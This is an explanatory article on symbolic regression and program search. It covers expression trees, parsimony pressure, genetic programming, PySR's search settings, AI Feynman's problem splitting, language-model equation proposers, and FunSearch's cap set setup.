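# Symbolic regression and program search: AI systems that return readable equations and code

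## What does it mean to search for a readable equation or program?

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning that searches for an equation that fits a set of data. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the method adjusts its constants until it passes close to the data. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, including which variables appear and which operations join them. Program search applies the same idea to computer code. A system generates many candidate programs, scores each one automatically, and builds new candidates from those that scored best.

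Symbolic regression and program search both return readable results, meaning that a trained person can go through them line by line. The best-known systems include PySR and AI Feynman, which return equations, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which return code written by a language model.

### Three answers to one prediction task

Suppose someone has measured the gravitational force between many pairs of bodies and wants to predict it for a new pair, given the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) opens with this example. An ideal search would return Newton's formula, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where G is a constant.

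A program could do the same job in a few lines. It could also include things a formula handles awkwardly, such as a loop that adds up the pull of many bodies or a separate rule for bodies that touch.

The third option is a neural network. It multiplies the three inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this over several layers. A small network with two layers of 64 units has 4,481 adjustable numbers. Trained on enough measurements, it might predict the force very well, but nobody could tell from reading those numbers that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A model is called a black box when a person cannot follow its workings by reading it.

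The formula also allows a check that the network does not. In *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) point out that people can analyse how an equation behaves outside the range of the data, for instance as a variable grows very large. It is easy to see from Newton's formula that the force falls towards zero as the distance grows.

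### A formula as a tree

Most of these systems store an equation as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the leaves. In the tree for Newton's formula, division is at the top. The left branch multiplies G by the product of m₁ and m₂, and the right branch multiplies r by r. The tree has four operations and five leaves (G, m₁, m₂, r and r again), so its size is 9. La Cava and colleagues count size this way in SRBench, the field's main benchmark. For programs, the usual measure is the number of lines or tokens (words or symbols) of code.

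Every tree the search considers is a candidate. An automatic test, called the evaluator, runs each candidate on the data and returns a score, here the average squared gap between predicted and measured force. This example uses four invented measurements, in units that make G equal to 2. The masses, distance and force (m₁, m₂, r, F) are (1, 2, 1, 4), (2, 2, 2, 2), (3, 4, 2, 6) and (3, 3, 3, 2). Five candidates, each with its best-fitting constant c, score as follows.

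| Candidate | Size | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 2.75 |
| c × m₁ × m₂ | 5 | 3.53 |
| c × m₁ × m₂ / r | 7 | 1.25 |
| c × m₁ × m₂ / (r × r) | 9 | 0 |
| c × m₁ × m₂ / (r × r + m₁ − m₁) | 13 | 0 |

The last candidate shows bloat, which is growth in size without a matching gain in score. The term m₁ − m₁ is always zero, so its four extra nodes don't change the result. Bloated candidates take longer to run and are harder to read.

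One remedy is parsimony pressure, any rule in the search that penalises size. The simplest version adds a fixed penalty per node to the error. At a penalty of 0.1, Newton's formula totals 0.9 and the padded version 1.3, so the search selects Newton's formula. At 0.5, Newton's formula totals 4.5 but the bare constant in the first row totals only 3.25, so the search selects the constant. Too heavy a penalty therefore favours tiny formulas that explain nothing, and the right setting differs from problem to problem.

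Another approach is to postpone the choice and keep the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front unless another is at least as good on both accuracy and size and better on at least one of them. In the table, the front consists of the candidates of sizes 1, 7 and 9. The candidate of size 5 is excluded because the bare constant is both smaller and more accurate, and the padded formula is excluded because Newton's is equally accurate with fewer nodes. A person can then choose from the front by deciding how much extra accuracy justifies an extra operation.

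### Breeding formulas

The standard way to produce new candidates is genetic programming, which keeps a population of trees and changes, recombines and selects them over many rounds. The computer scientist John Koza did the most to establish it. Koza (1994), in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, describes a run that begins with hundreds or thousands of random programs. Nearly all of them perform terribly, but some do slightly better than others. The better a program scores, the more likely the system is to copy it into the next round or use it as a parent.

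Recombination, which Koza calls crossover, swaps randomly chosen branches between two parents. If one parent is c × m₁ × m₂ / r and the other is m₁ + r × r, swapping the r under the division sign for the branch r × r produces Newton's formula and the useless m₁ + r. Because whole branches change places, the children are always valid expressions. Mutation replaces a random part of a single parent with something new. It could have reached Newton's formula by turning the r under the division sign into r × r. Koza reports that scoring the candidates typically takes most of the computing time, which is why these methods suit problems with a fast automatic test.

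Researchers were using machines to look for equations before Koza. Virgolin and Pissis trace the problem back to Gerwin in 1974 and Langley in 1981, who built up expressions by applying one rule of thumb after another to the data, and they credit Cramer and Hicklin with early forms of genetic programming in the mid-1980s. Koza showed that one general procedure could handle both formulas and programs. In an early demonstration, *A genetic approach to econometric modeling*, his procedure rediscovered the exchange equation of economics, M = PQ/V, which relates the money supply to prices, output and the speed at which money circulates. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) compared 25 current methods of symbolic regression in *Call for Action* and noted that many are still variations on Koza's.

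*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) brought the idea to a wide scientific audience. Schmidt and Lipson used motion tracking to record oscillators and pendulums, then searched for conservation laws, which describe quantities that stay the same as the system moves. But infinitely many expressions stay the same for trivial reasons, such as sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1 for every x. To rule these out, their evaluator estimated from the data how fast one variable changed relative to another, derived the same ratio from the candidate equation by calculus, and scored how closely the two matched.

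The system returned about ten equations, each the most accurate it had found for its size, and a person chose among them. For the double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, which moves chaotically), accuracy jumped at a certain size and barely improved beyond it. The equation at that size was the pendulum's exact energy law. Finding it took 30 hours or more on 32 processor cores. Starting the search with terms from the equations of simpler systems cut this to seven or eight hours. The method became the basis of Eureqa, a commercial program that some later researchers treated as the gold standard.

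Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their algorithm needed no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, dispute this. They prove that the published scoring formula, taken literally, gives every candidate the same score in systems with more than two variables. They also reconstruct the formula that Schmidt and Lipson probably used, and show that it gives higher scores to candidates that satisfy a consequence of Hamilton's equations or, with a sign changed, Newton's second law. *Science* rejected their comment, but the mathematics is short and looks right. The pendulum equations are still correct, but the search did not start from nothing, because some of the physics was already in the evaluator.

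### Why not try every formula?

A computer can try every possible formula if the formulas are very small. With four kinds of leaf (G, m₁, m₂ and r) and the four operations of arithmetic, the number of trees with n operations is Cₙ × 4ⁿ × 4ⁿ⁺¹, where Cₙ, the nth Catalan number, counts the possible tree shapes. With one operation there are 64 trees. With four, enough for Newton's formula, there are about 3.7 million, which a computer can still test easily. With ten there are about 74 quadrillion, and a machine testing a million per second would need more than 2,300 years. Many of these trees are duplicates (m₁ × m₂ equals m₂ × m₁), and pruning removes a lot of them, but the growth stays exponential. The count also leaves out constants, which can take any value.

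Virgolin and Pissis prove that symbolic regression is NP-hard, which gives strong reason to doubt that any fast method, even one that doesn't visit every tree, can always find the best formula. An algorithm that always did so in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other problems that have no known fast solution.

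Their proof turns a known hard problem, unbounded subset sum, into symbolic regression. The problem is to decide whether some combination of whole numbers from a given list, repeats allowed, adds up exactly to a target. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can make 31 but not 29. In the symbolic regression version, the numbers become a dataset with one row, x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15, the target becomes the value to predict, and addition is the only operation allowed. An expression with zero error, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ for 31, exists exactly when the subset sum problem has a solution. A perfect equation-finder would therefore solve every subset sum problem. Allowing free constants does not make the problem easier, because a second row made up entirely of zeros forces any added constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same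 conclusion using a hard problem about linking points in a network.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Physicists rarely work with a one-row dataset and addition alone, so many real problems may be easier. Still, the result explains why, as Virgolin and Pissis describe the field, methods either guarantee the best answer within a small, restricted set of formulas or search widely with heuristics, rules that tend to find good solutions but don't guarantee the best one. Genetic programming is a heuristic, so a shorter or more accurate equation than the one it returns may well exist.

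### Many good answers

Even a perfect search would often find several equations that fit almost equally well, because measurements contain noise. On noisy data, a force proportional to 1/r^2 may fit no better than one proportional to 1/r^2.01. The Rashomon set is the set of all models f in a given class whose error is within a small margin ε of that of the best model f*, so that Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

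*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) advises choosing a margin small enough that the extra error makes no practical difference. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example of staying within 1% of the best model's accuracy. The class of models matters as much as the margin. It can be narrow, such as decision trees of a fixed depth, or it can mix several kinds of model, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes explicit. If the set of models within the margin is large, it may include a readable one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses this possibility to argue for simple models.

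### Readable is not the same as interpretable

A person can read a formula without knowing what it will do. It therefore helps to use "readable" to describe only the notation, and to call an equation or program "interpretable" only if a person can predict what it does and explain why it works.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a strict version of the first half, which he calls simulatability. A model meets this standard if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. Newton's formula meets it easily, but the small network described earlier needs 4,352 multiplications for one prediction, which would take about twelve hours at ten seconds each. Because the standard depends on size, any type of model can fail it. A linear equation with thousands of terms fails, as does a very long list of rules, and a compact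 neural network could be more transparent than either. Lipton adds a separate requirement that each part of the model should have an intuitive meaning. Even a short equation in x₁₇ and x₃ fails this requirement if nobody knows what x₁₇ measures.

In 2016, Kim and colleagues proposed a test based on the user rather than the model. It asks whether people using a method can "correctly and efficiently predict" what it will produce, as quoted in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025). Herrmann and Pallez also want people to understand the reasons behind a method's behaviour and be able to learn something new from them. This distinction matters in practice, even for short programs. One that they studied, which FunSearch had produced for packing items into bins, is only a few lines long, yet they had to run repeated experiments to find out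 how it behaved.

Most research on symbolic regression reports a model's size because size is easier to measure than how well people understand the model. La Cava and colleagues also report size, but they warn that it is only a proxy and that a simple model can still be uninterpretable or wrong.

Two questions remain about systems that search for readable results. How much performance do they lose by excluding everything a person could not read? And how large can their equations and programs grow before people can no longer understand them?

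## How do PySR and AI Feynman find an equation in data?

PySR and AI Feynman both turn a table of numbers into an equation, but they search in very different ways. PySR evolves a population of equations, as Koza did, and adds methods to keep the population varied and the constants well fitted. AI Feynman first looks for structure in the data, such as two variables that matter only through their difference, and uses it to break a hard problem into easier ones. The search rules affect both the accuracy and the length of the result because they determine how long an equation can grow and which one the user sees first.

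### Breeding equations on islands

PySR is a free Python package. The user supplies the data, lists the operations that may appear (perhaps +, ×, / and cos), and can change the maximum size of an expression, which is 30 nodes by default. According to PySR's *API Reference*, a search runs 31 separate populations, called islands, of 27 expressions each, so it holds 837 candidates at a time. Each island evolves on its own for a while, which makes it harder for a single early success to take over the search.

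PySR chooses parents by tournament. It draws 15 of an island's 27 expressions at random and ranks them, mainly by error. The top expression wins with probability 0.982, the second with probability about 0.018, and the rest with rapidly shrinking probabilities. Most of the variety in parents comes from the random draw, since any given expression, including the island's best, is left out of 12 in 27 tournaments on average.

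PySR copies the winner and changes the copy. By default, about half of the mutations rotate part of the tree, which regroups an expression without adding anything to it, so (a + b) × c might become a + (b × c). Another 29% add a node and 10% delete one. The rest make changes such as swapping one operation for another, changing which variable a leaf refers to, or slightly changing a constant. About one time in 40, PySR uses crossover instead, exchanging branches between two parents. The new expression replaces the oldest one on the island rather than the worst. A good expression therefore lasts only if its descendants also do well, but PySR keeps a permanent list, called the hall of fame, of the most accurate equation it has found at each size.

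After a round of evolution, PySR simplifies the expressions, for instance by merging 2 + 3 into 5, and then adjusts their constants. Without this adjustment, the search could easily discard a formula that has the right form but the wrong constant. In the previous section's four invented gravity measurements, G equals 2. Newton's formula fits them with an average squared error of 0 when its constant is 2, but the error rises to 3.75 when the constant is 1. That is worse than the error of 2.75 from predicting the same number every time, regardless of the masses and distance.

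PySR fits constants with BFGS, a standard method that uses the slope of the error, and how that slope changes, to adjust all the constants at once. Because this takes time, each expression has only a 14% chance of being fitted in a given round, and the fit stops after eight steps. Some expressions then migrate, with copies from the hall of fame replacing about 6% of an island's population and copies from other islands replacing a much smaller share. PySR repeats this loop of evolving, simplifying and optimising for 100 rounds by default. Even the 40-round demonstration in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* involves hundreds of thousands of mutations and evaluations.

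### A penalty on crowded sizes

A fixed penalty per node is hard to set, as the earlier gravity example showed. PySR offers one but sets it to zero by default. Instead, it counts how often expressions of each size have appeared recently. In a tournament, it multiplies an expression's error by a factor that grows exponentially with the share of expressions that have the same size. If expressions of size 12 are common and those of size 5 are rare, an expression of size 12 has to be far more accurate to beat one of size 5. At the default setting, each extra tenth of a percentage point in a size's share multiplies the error by about 2.8.

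This rule spreads the search over all sizes rather than favouring small expressions, so short equations keep improving alongside long ones and the final list has a decent candidate at each size. It also gives incomplete formulas some protection. In the gravity table, c × m₁ × m₂ had a higher error than the bare constant, even though it contains most of Newton's formula. A search that kept only the most accurate expressions would discard it before trying to divide it by r².

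Users can also adjust the search to favor equations they find readable. They can count an exponential as three nodes and a plus sign as one, or forbid a cosine inside another cosine. If they supply units, PySR adds a penalty of 1,000 to the error of any equation whose units don't match.

The settings described so far belong to version 1. According to PySR's *Migrating from v1 to v2*, version 2 raises the chance of crossover from 2.59% to 20% and adjusts the mix of mutations during the search, based on which ones have been succeeding. To let the search leave dead ends, it also turns on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that makes an expression worse, but does so less often as the round goes on. Different versions of PySR may therefore return different equations for the same data.

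### Which equation does PySR hand over?

At the end of a run PySR has a Pareto front and has to mark one equation on it as the default for making predictions. It gives each equation a score, which is the fall in the logarithm of the error since the previous equation on the front, divided by the number of nodes added:

score = (ln previous error − ln error) / (size − previous size)

Because the score uses the logarithm of the error, cutting the error from 10 to 5 counts as much as cutting it from 0.010 to 0.005. By default, PySR first drops every equation whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front, then picks the highest-scoring equation that remains. Suppose a search has returned four equations.

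| Size | Error | Score | Error at most 0.675 (1.5 × 0.45)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | no |
| 3 | 4 | 0.46 | no |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.52 | yes |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.01 | yes |

The size-7 equation scores (ln 4 − ln 0.5) / 4, or 0.52. The size-15 equation has eight more nodes and reduces the error by only a tenth, so it scores 0.01. Only these two pass the cut-off, and PySR picks the size-7 equation.

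PySR's choice is sensitive to the error of the largest equation on the list. If the equation of size 15 had an error of 0.3 instead of 0.45, the cut-off would drop to 0.45 and exclude the equation of size 7, whose error is 0.5. PySR would then pick the equation of size 15, even though its score would be only 0.06. On noisy data, where a long equation can lower its error by fitting the noise, the cut-off could exclude a shorter equation that is closer to the truth.

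The cut-off exists because the score alone can favour an equation that fits poorly, as PySR's own demonstration shows. The data consist of 100 points with five input variables, and the hidden rule, y = 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5, uses only two of them. The front runs from a constant with an error of 42.4, through x₀² with an error of 3.44, to an equation of size 8 with an error of 0.25 and finally one of size 10 with an error of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the last equation has an infinite score, so PySR selects it. If the search had stopped just before finding that equation, x₀² would have had the highest score, at 1.26. The cut-off would have ruled out x₀² and left the equation of size 8, which includes the cosine and lacks only the −0.5.

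PySR printed the winning equation as (cos(x₃) − 0.19699) × 2.53821 + x₀², in a slightly different form from the rule behind the data. The rule's −0.5 appears only after multiplying out the bracket. The user can override PySR's choice by asking for the most accurate equation or the one with the highest score, or by picking a row from the list.

### How AI Feynman takes a problem apart

PySR makes few assumptions about where the data came from. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) instead relies on properties that are common in physics formulas. The variables in these formulas have units, and many of the formulas are low-degree polynomials or contain one. Some depend on two variables only through their difference or ratio, and some split into two factors that share no variables. AI Feynman tests for these properties one after another. Whenever it finds one, it rewrites the problem as one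 or more smaller problems and starts again on each.

Its treatment of gravity shows how this works. Here the table doesn't give the distance between the bodies. It has nine input columns: G, the two masses, and three coordinates for each body. The formula to find is

F = G m₁ m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

**Dimensional analysis** comes first. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so AI Feynman writes the units of each variable as a list of whole-number powers of metres, seconds, kilograms and so on, and solves a set of linear equations to find combinations in which the units cancel. G m₁² / x₁² has the units of a force, and dividing F by it leaves a pure number. The inputs become six ratios: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. Three units are involved, and this step has removed three variables. What remains to be found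 is

a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²]

AI Feynman tries **polynomial fitting** next because it is quick. It tests every polynomial up to degree four by solving linear equations for the coefficients. This fails here because the remaining formula is a ratio.

AI Feynman then uses **brute force**, testing every valid expression in order of length, starting with those of one symbol. It writes each expression as a string without brackets, so x + y becomes "xy+". The remaining gravity formula is too long for this search.

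AI Feynman now uses a neural network to simplify the problem. To test whether c and d matter only through their difference, a form of symmetry, AI Feynman must add the same amount to both and check whether the output stays the same. The table almost never contains two rows that differ in exactly this way, so Udrescu and Tegmark train a network to predict the output from the inputs, typically on 80,000 examples, and run the test on the network. If the output changes by less than seven times the network's usual error, AI Feynman accepts the symmetry. In the gravity problem it finds two symmetries and replaces c and d with g = c − d, and e and f with h = e − f, which leaves four variables.

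The network also reveals whether a formula separates into factors. If f(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y, then for any fixed values p and q,

f(x, y) = f(x, q) × f(p, y) / f(p, q)

For f = xy, the right-hand side is xq × py / pq, which simplifies to xy. For f = x + y the test fails: with x = y = 1 and p = q = 3, the right-hand side is 4 × 4 / 6, or about 2.7, while f(1, 1) is 2. In the gravity problem, the test shows that the formula is a function of a alone times a function of b, g and h. AI Feynman splits the problem into these two functions and starts over on each.

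Both halves are now easy to solve. The first is a, which is a polynomial. The second, 1 / [(b − 1)² + g² + h²], is not a polynomial, but AI Feynman also repeats its polynomial and brute-force attempts on transformed outputs, such as the square root, the logarithm or the inverse. The inverse of this half is a polynomial of degree two. Multiplying the halves together and putting the original variables back gives Newton's law. The process took 5,975 seconds (about 100 minutes). The problem was among the most demanding in the test set because it needed a million data points and almost noise-free data.

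AI Feynman uses the neural network, a black-box model, only to supply values between the measured points. It discards the network once the structure is clear, so the network does not appear in the final equation. The network must be very accurate within the range of the data, because its errors act like noise in later steps, but it doesn't have to predict well outside that range.

### Where the brute force runs out

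Most of the 100 formulas in Udrescu and Tegmark's main test set did not need the network. Dimensional analysis followed by brute force solved the majority, often in less than half a minute, and about a quarter needed only dimensional analysis. When brute force turns up several formulas that fit, AI Feynman picks the one with the smallest total of

log₂ N + λ log₂(error / 10⁻¹⁵)

where N is the formula's position in the list of all strings tried and λ is the square root of the number of data points. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to state the formula, and the second charges for inaccuracy. With 100 data points λ is 10, so a formula with half the error wins as long as it comes less than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times further down the list.

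The two problems that AI Feynman failed in a harder test show how steeply the time needed for a brute-force search can rise. One was the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves. Dimensional analysis reduced it to a²(1 + a)/b⁵ times a constant, which separates into a part with a and a part with b. But the fifth power made the outputs vary so widely that the network was not accurate enough to pass the separability test, and brute force on the unsplit formula would have taken about two years. Brute force on the other problem, a formula from electrostatics, would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe, partly because of the notation. The formula contains 4π, which takes seven symbols to write in AI Feynman's alphabet, and Udrescu and Tegmark point out that the factor would vanish if the problem used Coulomb's constant.

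### The contest with Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark took their 100 main test formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and compared AI Feynman with Eureqa, the commercial program based on Schmidt and Lipson's work. Each program had at most two hours of processor time per formula. A program's answer counted as correct only if algebra could reduce the difference between it and the true formula to zero. AI Feynman solved all 100 and Eureqa solved 71, or 68 according to the paper's conclusion.

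The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Udrescu and Tegmark improved the program and tuned its settings while working on these 100 formulas. They say the formulas should count as a training set. A better test is the 20 harder formulas from graduate textbooks, which they chose and ran only after they had finished changing the program. AI Feynman solved 18 of these and Eureqa solved three.

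Knowledge of units helped AI Feynman but did not account for most of its lead, since it still solved 93 of the 100 main formulas without dimensional analysis. Without that step, it had to use its neural network much more. For the gravity formula, it used the network six times, to form the three coordinate differences, to group G with the masses one at a time, and to factor out the result.

The data suited AI Feynman, though, because they were plentiful, evenly spread and free of noise, and came from the kind of formula it was built to recognise. On another published set of test problems, made up mostly of arbitrary combinations of functions, it solved 66.7% against Eureqa's 48.9%. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute the smaller lead to the lack of symmetry and separability in those formulas. These early figures are weak evidence of how often current methods recover the true formula from noisy data.

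Udrescu and Tegmark explain why genetic search falls behind AI Feynman. Each time AI Feynman removes a variable, it has almost certainly moved closer to the answer. A genetic search moves toward more accurate formulas, but a more accurate formula may have the wrong shape, and the search can get stuck there. If the true formula is a ratio, its numerator and denominator may both be useless predictors on their own, and the search will discard them before it can combine them. PySR's islands, annealing and protection of formulas of rare sizes make this less likely, but they can't rule it out.

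### AI Feynman 2.0

The first version of AI Feynman accepted or rejected a symmetry by comparing an error with a fixed threshold, so one bad early decision could ruin the rest of the search. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of these thresholds with a Pareto front. The program keeps a separate front for each piece of the problem and trims the combined list each time it joins two pieces.

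AI Feynman 2.0 measures both quantities in bits. The formula for kinetic energy at everyday speeds, m × v × v / 2, uses four different symbols (m, v, × and /) six times in all, which takes 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 bits. The number 2 adds log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, for a total of 13.6. An arbitrary decimal near 1 takes about 30 bits to write to nine decimal places. PySR, by contrast, counts any constant as one node, whether it is 2 or 2.5382123. AI Feynman 2.0 also tries rounding its fitted constants to whole numbers or simple fractions, and keeps the rounded versions that belong on the front.

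Given data on mass, speed, the speed of light and kinetic energy, the program returned a front of four formulas. The classical mv²/2 and Einstein's relativistic formula stood out at its corners, where a small increase in length greatly improved accuracy. Physicists use both, depending on the speeds involved, so the simpler formula isn't a failed attempt at the longer one.

The new version also detects many more kinds of structure. The first version could detect when x and y affect the output only through their sum, difference, product or ratio, while the new one can detect when they do so only through some combination h(x, y), even if h is unknown. It uses the gradient of the trained network, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes. For (x² + y²) × z, the rates for x and y are 2xz and 2yz. Their ratio is x/y, which does not depend on z, so x and y act as a unit. For xz +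 y, the rates are z and 1, so their ratio depends on z, and x and y do not act as a unit. The program searches for h only after this test succeeds.

Udrescu and colleagues tried both versions on 12 new formulas with structure of this kind. The old version solved five. The new one solved all 12, along with four of the 17 problems the old version had failed to solve earlier. The new version also tolerated far more noise. Splitting a problem helps only while more than one variable is left, so a long formula in a single variable, such as α³e^(−α) cos α sin α [cos α sin² α − 1], goes straight to brute force, which runs out of time. The program also missed a formula containing tanh, because tanh wasn't on its list of functions and writing it with exponentials took too long.

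Someone still has to choose variables that make the formula short. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applies the method to the Moon's orbit and identifies this reliance on expert preparation, especially the choice of coordinates, as a main limit of automated symbolic regression.

### Fitting every constant, or training a generator

Operon, a fast genetic programming system written in C++, follows the same general plan but puts most of its extra effort into constants. According to *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024), Operon turns the fixed numbers in a candidate into adjustable parameters, adds further adjustable coefficients to the tree, and fits them all together with the Levenberg–Marquardt method. This method estimates how a small change in each constant would shift each prediction, then solves for the set of changes that best cancels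 the errors, taking smaller steps where the estimate is poor. In Newton's formula the constant is a plain multiplier, so essentially one step takes it from 1 to 2.

PySR fits the constants of only a fraction of its expressions in each round, whereas Operon fits them for every candidate it evaluates. Operon therefore rarely rejects an equation of the right form just because its constants are off, but its extra coefficients make equations longer. Its approach ranked first on average in a large comparison of how well different methods' equations predict.

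*Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, 2019) replaces the population of candidate expressions with a recurrent neural network, which writes expressions one symbol at a time. At first, the network writes more or less at random. The system samples a batch of expressions, scores them on the data, and adjusts the network to make expressions like the good ones more likely. Petersen describes this as using a large model to search "the space of small models".

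The usual way to train such a network is to raise its average score, but a search needs only one excellent equation. A network that always writes formulas scoring 0.6 has a better average than one that usually scores 0.1 and occasionally 1.0, but only the second finds the answer. Petersen therefore used a "risk-seeking" rule, which trains the network only on the best formulas in each batch, say the top 5%. The method recovered more of the exact formulas in its benchmark problems than Eureqa did, with and without added noise.

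Researchers still use both approaches. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses Operon and DSO, a framework developed from Petersen's method, to search for compact formulas in physics.

### Language models that propose equations

Genetic programming and Petersen's network start with no information about what the variables mean, so labelling a column "distance" makes no difference to them. A large language model is trained on a great deal of physics text and can use such labels to make an educated guess at the equation. *LLM-SR* (2024) introduced a system that uses this knowledge. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the language model proposes equations as short programs, a numerical optimiser fits their constants, and the scores on the data guide the next proposals in an evolutionary loop.

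The model writes only a skeleton, an equation with blanks for the numbers. For the gravity data it might write `p[0] * m1 * m2 / r ** p[1]`, and the optimiser would then find that both blanks should be 2. This split works well because language models are good at suggesting plausible forms and much worse at guessing that a constant is 2.5382. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a later system, also uses a model to write skeletons and optimisers to fill them in.

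The drawback is that a language model may have memorized the answer. Newton's law appears many times in its training data, as do most of the formulas in the Feynman set, so success on them may be recall rather than discovery. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to prevent this with 239 less familiar problems. Of these, 111 are transformed versions of known physical models, much like rearranging Newton's law to find the distance from the force. The other 128 are synthetic problems from four scientific fields. The best system in the original tests, in April 2025, scored 31%. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the score is less useful for judging current models than for showing how much earlier scores depended on familiar formulas.

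*SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a language model for symbolic regression on a large set of physically grounded synthetic data. Training rewards the model for getting the equation's skeleton right, respecting physical constraints and writing valid syntax. The model produced exactly the right skeleton for 57.98% of the Feynman problems in SRBench. That is a strong result, but because the equations are famous, it doesn't rule out that the model had memorized some of them.

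A language model can also guide a conventional search. LaSR, the system in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024), uses a language model to describe what promising equations have in common, for example that an effect falls with the square of a distance. It stores these descriptions, called concepts, in a library and uses them to steer later rounds of the search. LaSR beat the leading methods of its time on the Feynman equations. However, a concept can help the search by coincidence and then mislead a scientist who takes it as an explanation. LaSR also cannot ensure that its concepts agree with one another.

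*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-PySR, which gives the language model less control over the result. Agents built on the model control how PySR searches, while PySR still generates the equations and fits the constants. Xie and colleagues chose this design partly to reduce the risk that a model's output overrides the numerical evidence. PySR comes with a file of instructions for AI agents, drawn from its documentation and hundreds of forum threads, so ordinary users can now set up something similar.

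## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, search for computer programs instead of equations. They use Koza's loop, but a language model replaces random mutation and crossover, and the better programs go into the model's later prompts. Most random changes to code are useless, while a model trained on human code mostly writes valid programs and occasionally produces a useful idea.

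FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both return readable code. A FunSearch program constructs the answer directly, while an AlphaEvolve program is often a procedure that searches for it. A person may understand every line of such a search procedure and still be unable to explain the answer it finds, which can be a long list of numbers.

### What the person writes

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch for problems where checking an answer is easy but finding a good one is hard. A person writes the evaluator and a skeleton containing the routine parts of the program. The language model rewrites only the function in the skeleton that makes the difficult decision.

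The main example is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and the arithmetic wraps around, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points are on a line exactly when they add to zero in every position. In two dimensions, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line, because each position adds to 3, which wraps to 0. The points (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) also form a line, although they don't look straight on paper. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and no cap set in two dimensions is larger.

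Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that the search space contains around 3^1,600 possibilities, too many to try them all.

Their skeleton builds a cap set greedily. It gives every point a priority, adds the point with the highest priority, crosses out all points that would complete a line with two points already in the set, and repeats until no points are left. The model writes the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number. The evaluator counts the points in the finished set. The skeleton crosses out illegal points itself, so any priority function that runs produces a valid cap set, though a bad function can produce a smaller one.

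The search starts from a function that returns 0 for every point. The skeleton breaks ties in counting order, so in two dimensions it takes (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), which is in line with them, and ends with the four-point set above. In n dimensions it always ends with the 2ⁿ points with no coordinate equal to 2. In eight dimensions, FunSearch therefore started from a set of 256 points, while the record at the time was 496.

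### A prompt made of earlier attempts

FunSearch builds each prompt from two of the better priority functions it has found, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1` in order of increasing score. Below them it adds the first line of `priority_v2`, and the model writes the rest. The names suggest that each version improves on the last, so the natural continuation is a better function. Two examples worked better than one, but adding more helped little.

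The model writes four new functions for each prompt. In the cap set runs, an evaluator limited each one to 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. FunSearch throws away functions that crash, run out of time or return an invalid result, and stores the rest with their scores.

Like PySR, FunSearch divides its population into islands. It has ten, and each new program joins the island that supplied its two examples. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the five islands whose best programs have the lowest scores and restarts each from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island. These resets remove stalled lines of programs within hours and let promising ones run longer.

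Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every test input. It picks a group, favouring high scores, and then a program within the group, favouring short ones. The preference for high scores grows as programs accumulate and resets after every 30,000 programs. The preference for short code is a form of parsimony pressure, but it applies only within a group, so it doesn't favour a short program over a longer one that scores higher.

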